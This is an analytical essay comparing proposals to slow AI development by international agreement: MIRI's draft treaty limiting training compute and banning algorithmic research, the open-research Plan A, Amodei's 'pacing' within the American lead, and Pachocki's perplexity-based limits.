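If AI systems can rediscover hidden methods, a country gains less time by hiding them. Several proposals therefore depend on an agreement about which research to do and how fast. One would ban much AI research worldwide, and another would open all of it to inspection. American AI companies have made a more modest proposal, to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

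### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a ban on building superintelligence. Its best-known members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

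Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ceiling is below what developers had already used by early 2025.

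A limit on training computation weakens as methods improve, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency doubled every year. R1 used four times the limit, so after two years a developer could legally train an equally good model. After about nine years, a developer could do so without permission. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

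The book's website carries a version of the treaty, in which If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* lists five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for creating frontier models, or for making AI cheaper to develop or use
- ways to train models on scattered computers or consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips.

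An international agency would classify all such work as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and the agency reviewed it. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and no member could fund, host, teach or publish it.

The treaty's publication rule is thus part of a wider ban on doing the research, which a closed state could defeat by ignoring it.

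The rule also resembles the American "born secret" doctrine, which the treaty's notes discuss. Under either, a scientist could acquire forbidden knowledge just by having an idea. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would require each country to have a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and penalties harsh enough to deter deliberate ones. In the United States, such penalties would raise the free-speech question that the courts never settled in the *Progressive* case.

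### Checking chips and checking researchers

Inspectors could check compliance with the limit on training more easily than with the ban on research. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues propose locating the chips through supply records, power consumption, inspections and intelligence reports.

A new algorithm leaves fewer traces, so the checks on research focus on people. The agency could interview scientists who used to do restricted work, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations that might be hiding something. These checks may have some chance of working, because few people have the relevant experience. The treaty's notes cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build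 a frontier model.

But Luan was estimating who could lead such a project, and many more people could contribute a useful idea to one. The inspectors would also start with a list of known researchers, while a closed state could train new ones. Even so, the draft provides for much stronger verification than the 1972 biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections. The chip controls would probably be the main restraint even on secret research, since a hidden team could invent a method but would struggle to test it at scale.

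The agency would have to tell scientists which subjects it had banned, and a state outside the treaty could use that information to find promising ideas. The five broad categories reveal little, but a precise line between controlled and banned work could reveal much more, as the missing fission papers did to Flerov.

### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues largely accept that some states will not comply. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

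The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a coalition that would refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to countries that don't join. This is possible because few companies can supply either. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, while countries outside would face trade restrictions. A researcher who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

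If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chips, and it would face the same measures if it later tried to develop superintelligence.

Such threats might stop a small country, but they would be far less credible against China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons. The plan therefore depends on both countries wanting the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today. They also list the plan's drawbacks, which include losing useful AI and the American lead, and perhaps exposing some secrets during inspections.

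The MIRI team also admits that states outside the treaty could keep improving algorithms until the coalition's advantage in chips no longer mattered, but it expects this to take a country with few chips many years. That estimate is plausible only if Independence is false. Such a country can now read papers from laboratories with many chips and download the models they have released. Under the treaty, it would get no new papers and would have to find the improvements by itself. The wartime studies of scientists cut off from foreign journals suggest that this would slow it down, though it would still have everything already in print.

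### Whether Beijing would comply

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". In their view, governments cheat when they feel threatened, and any limit the United States accepted would let its rivals catch up or overtake it. They think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which no country would grant. They also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons, because bomb materials are scarce and bulky, while the resources needed to train advanced AI are changing quickly.

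The Soviet germ weapons programme supports McBride and Thierer's point about cheating. Their point about access is weaker against the MIRI draft, because inspectors can count chips without reading a company's code. But inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing, and finding out could leak secrets. McBride and Thierer's case would be strongest if efficient training methods made large clusters of chips unnecessary, which the MIRI researchers also fear. McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States should stay ahead, while the MIRI researchers conclude that governments should act before such methods exist.

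China could also break a treaty without its leaders deciding to. Local officials benefit from a successful local technology company, and regulators have little independence to resist them. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. They changed their behaviour only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI company with friends in local government might hide a training run, or split it into parts that each stayed below the limit.

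China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese nuclear sites under a treaty, alongside national regulators that answer to ministries led by the Communist Party. This arrangement can work without independent regulators, but only if the central government wants compliance. As China learns to make its own advanced chips, it will have less to lose by leaving an AI agreement.

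### Plan A and open research

Plan A, a proposal in the scenario *AI 2040* by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, would also limit AI development by agreement but leave research open. The United States, China and other countries would form a consortium whose members could see all AI research. If one member considered a line of work dangerous, the others would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Regulators would try to make most progress come from larger training runs, which they can monitor and ration, rather than from better algorithms.

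Openness is supposed to slow the search for new algorithms. A company that has to reveal a discovery at once can't earn much from being the only one to have it, so it has less reason to race. Outsiders could also see what the companies were doing and object.

The plan concedes a serious cost, which is that covert projects would get every published discovery immediately and nobody could take it back. Its authors' partial remedy is to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy:

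| Spreads easily | Spreads with difficulty |
|---|---|
| new model designs | huge collections of training exercises |
| better optimisation methods, which adjust a model during training | software and hardware designed together |
| | methods that work only with a great deal of computation |

There was a similar divide with the gas centrifuge, where Pakistan's engineers had the drawings but lacked practical experience. Plan A favours making AI progress depend mostly on that kind of experience. It therefore expects covert projects to read everything rather than work independently, and it tries to limit what they can gain from their reading.

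This would be hard to enforce. Researchers don't always know what they will find, and a project on large-scale training may produce a simple trick that works anywhere. The consortium could ban further work on the trick, but by then everyone would have seen it.

### Penalties for spreading ideas

In an online discussion of Plan A, a critic objected that it regulates data centres but not ideas. Somebody might publish an algorithm that lets a superhuman AI run on modest hardware, which would make limits on chips useless. The critic wanted governments to confine advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to make spreading it a serious crime. Ideally, the critic would close the AI laboratories.

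The critic accepted that secrecy aimed at foreigners would encourage Beijing and other governments to invest more in AI, the alarm effect described at the start. The proposed remedy was to station Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones.

One defender of Plan A replied that such penalties would damage public debate about the risks, because outsiders need information to judge whether a company's model is safe. The defender was still open to stricter rules if there were political will for them and a way to limit the damage.

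Another participant asked what would happen once the two governments had both seen a very efficient algorithm. Each could run it in secret, without a giant data centre that others could detect, and neither could trust the other not to. The critic had no real solution. The critic put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, and defended the restrictions as a way to delay the algorithm's discovery.

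The danger of secret defection does not support Plan A, though, because under Plan A every government and many companies would have the same algorithm. The critic's scheme would at least reduce the number of parties that could cheat. The defender's point about public judgement is stronger, because such agreements depend on voters and officials believing in the danger, and secrecy would hide much of the evidence from them.

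Clearances also seem unlikely to slow research as much as the critic hopes. Gross found no loss of later invention among wartime government contractors under secrecy orders. A few thousand cleared AI researchers with plenty of chips might continue almost as before.

The two sides also disagree about what drives discovery. The critic pointed out that AI researchers gave away most of their important advances, including the Transformer, so removing the profit from secrets might not slow them much. Researchers did share most of their advances until a few years ago, but OpenAI developed its first reasoning model as a trade secret, which Plan A aims to discourage.

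Plan A's risk depends largely on how much computation it takes to discover or use new algorithms. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress requires a lot of computation. If so, a covert project with few chips would gain little from open research, and the risk is tolerable. But if a powerful method could run on ordinary hardware, the critic would be right that controlling chips is not enough.

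### Slowing down within the lead

Most American companies would accept neither MIRI's ban nor the critic's penalties. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, for companies in democracies to agree on limits, and for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

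In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because if they slow down more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

To make his claim exact, suppose the American lead is L months and American companies slow to a fraction p of their normal speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − p months each month, so the Chinese companies catch up after L ÷ (1 − p) months. With a seven-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 14 months, or at three-quarters speed for 28, before the Chinese companies caught up. Either way, the Americans would give up seven months of progress, so the total delay always equals the lead.

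This calculation assumes Independence, because the Chinese companies keep their speed whatever the Americans do. Suppose instead that they make only a share *a* of their progress by their own work and get the rest by following American models and methods. When the Americans slow down, that second part slows too, and the possible delay rises to L ÷ a. The shares in this table are invented:

| Share of Chinese progress from own work | How long Americans could go at half speed | Total delay |
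|---|---|---|
| all | 14 months | 7 months |
| three-quarters | about 19 months | about 9 months |
| half | 28 months | 14 months |

Nobody knows the true share, and it would rise as the gap closed because there would be less left to copy. The lower rows are therefore somewhat optimistic. Still, if Chinese companies rely on American ones as heavily as the distillation estimates suggest, American companies could slow down for longer than Amodei's rule implies.

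Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also writes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own rule, democracies acting alone could then seldom gain more than six to 12 months, which is at best the low end of what he hopes for. To gain more, they would have to increase their lead or get China to slow down too.

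He therefore wants to increase the lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and do more to stop distillation. He would also protect model weights and confidential algorithmic information. Effective curbs on distillation could help more than a one-time gain in the lead, because they would slow China's progress and American companies could then slow by the same amount without losing ground. Anthropic hopes such measures will secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. It would also benefit commercially from some of them, since they protect its models from cheaper copies.

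In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed laws that would require safety tests and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has so far imposed a 14-day wait on itself. It also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Its American competitors did not have to wait, so this reduced Anthropic's lead but hardly affected that of the United States.

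Amodei still favours publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. Under his plan, companies would share safety research but protect methods for making models more capable. The two will sometimes overlap, because understanding a model better can also help a company improve it.

Some politicians think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. According to InfoCom, President Trump instead argues for lighter rules because of the risk that China will catch up.

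### How large a lead is enough

Qian doubts that any lead will ever seem large enough to permit a slowdown. On a trip to Washington, she repeatedly heard that the United States should first get further ahead and would then feel more comfortable about pacing. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

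Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Whenever tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to an advantage China has elsewhere. For instance, they note that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that extra power can't replace missing chips. If each answer only leads to a new worry, she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

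In 1952 Teller mistakenly believed that the Soviets might be ahead on the hydrogen bomb, which gives Qian some support. But her argument is stronger evidence that Americans exaggerate Chinese strength than that the present lead is sufficient. Under Amodei's rule, a government that wanted a year's delay would need a lead of about a year, or less if China depends heavily on American work. The government could announce the required lead in advance and promise to slow down once it had that lead. Nobody has made that promise, which is consistent with Qian's suspicion.

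Qian notes that the United States could widen its lead by using AI to improve AI faster, but that is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

### Publishing the score but not the method

Any shared limit requires companies to measure progress in a way that others can check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026). He went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), disclosing measurements that AI companies usually keep secret.

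Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The text comes in pieces called tokens, and for each one the model assigns a probability to what comes next. The logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

where N is the number of tokens and Σ means adding up over all of them. Lower is better. OpenAI measured its models on private computer code that it had kept out of their training. The last column below converts the scores into the probability a model typically gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

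| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives the score for the unreleased model, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives most of the others. Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki admits that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear where.

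OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he considers this urgent because AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation and not his proposed ceiling.

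Unlike the MIRI treaty's limit on computation, a perplexity limit would not need constant tightening as pre-training methods improved, because a better algorithm would improve a model's perplexity score even if the company used no more chips. But it would not capture progress made after pre-training. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though almost three years of rapid progress separated them. Most of that progress came from teaching models to reason, which a limit on perplexity alone would hardly have affected.

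Companies would also struggle to compare scores, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements OpenAI made on its private code. A shared test might solve that problem, and embedded evaluators would make sure that no company had trained its model on the answers.

Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The disclosure probably gave Chinese laboratories little technical help, since a score doesn't show how OpenAI achieved it. But it showed them that pre-training was again producing large gains after a long period of slow improvement, which could help a laboratory decide how to use scarce chips.

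No other developer had agreed to the proposal when The Vanguard USA reported it, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable measurements from other laboratories. If only American companies accepted a ceiling, they would face the constraint Amodei described. Their lead over China would shrink while the ceiling held them back, and a Chinese company that reached the same level could overtake them.
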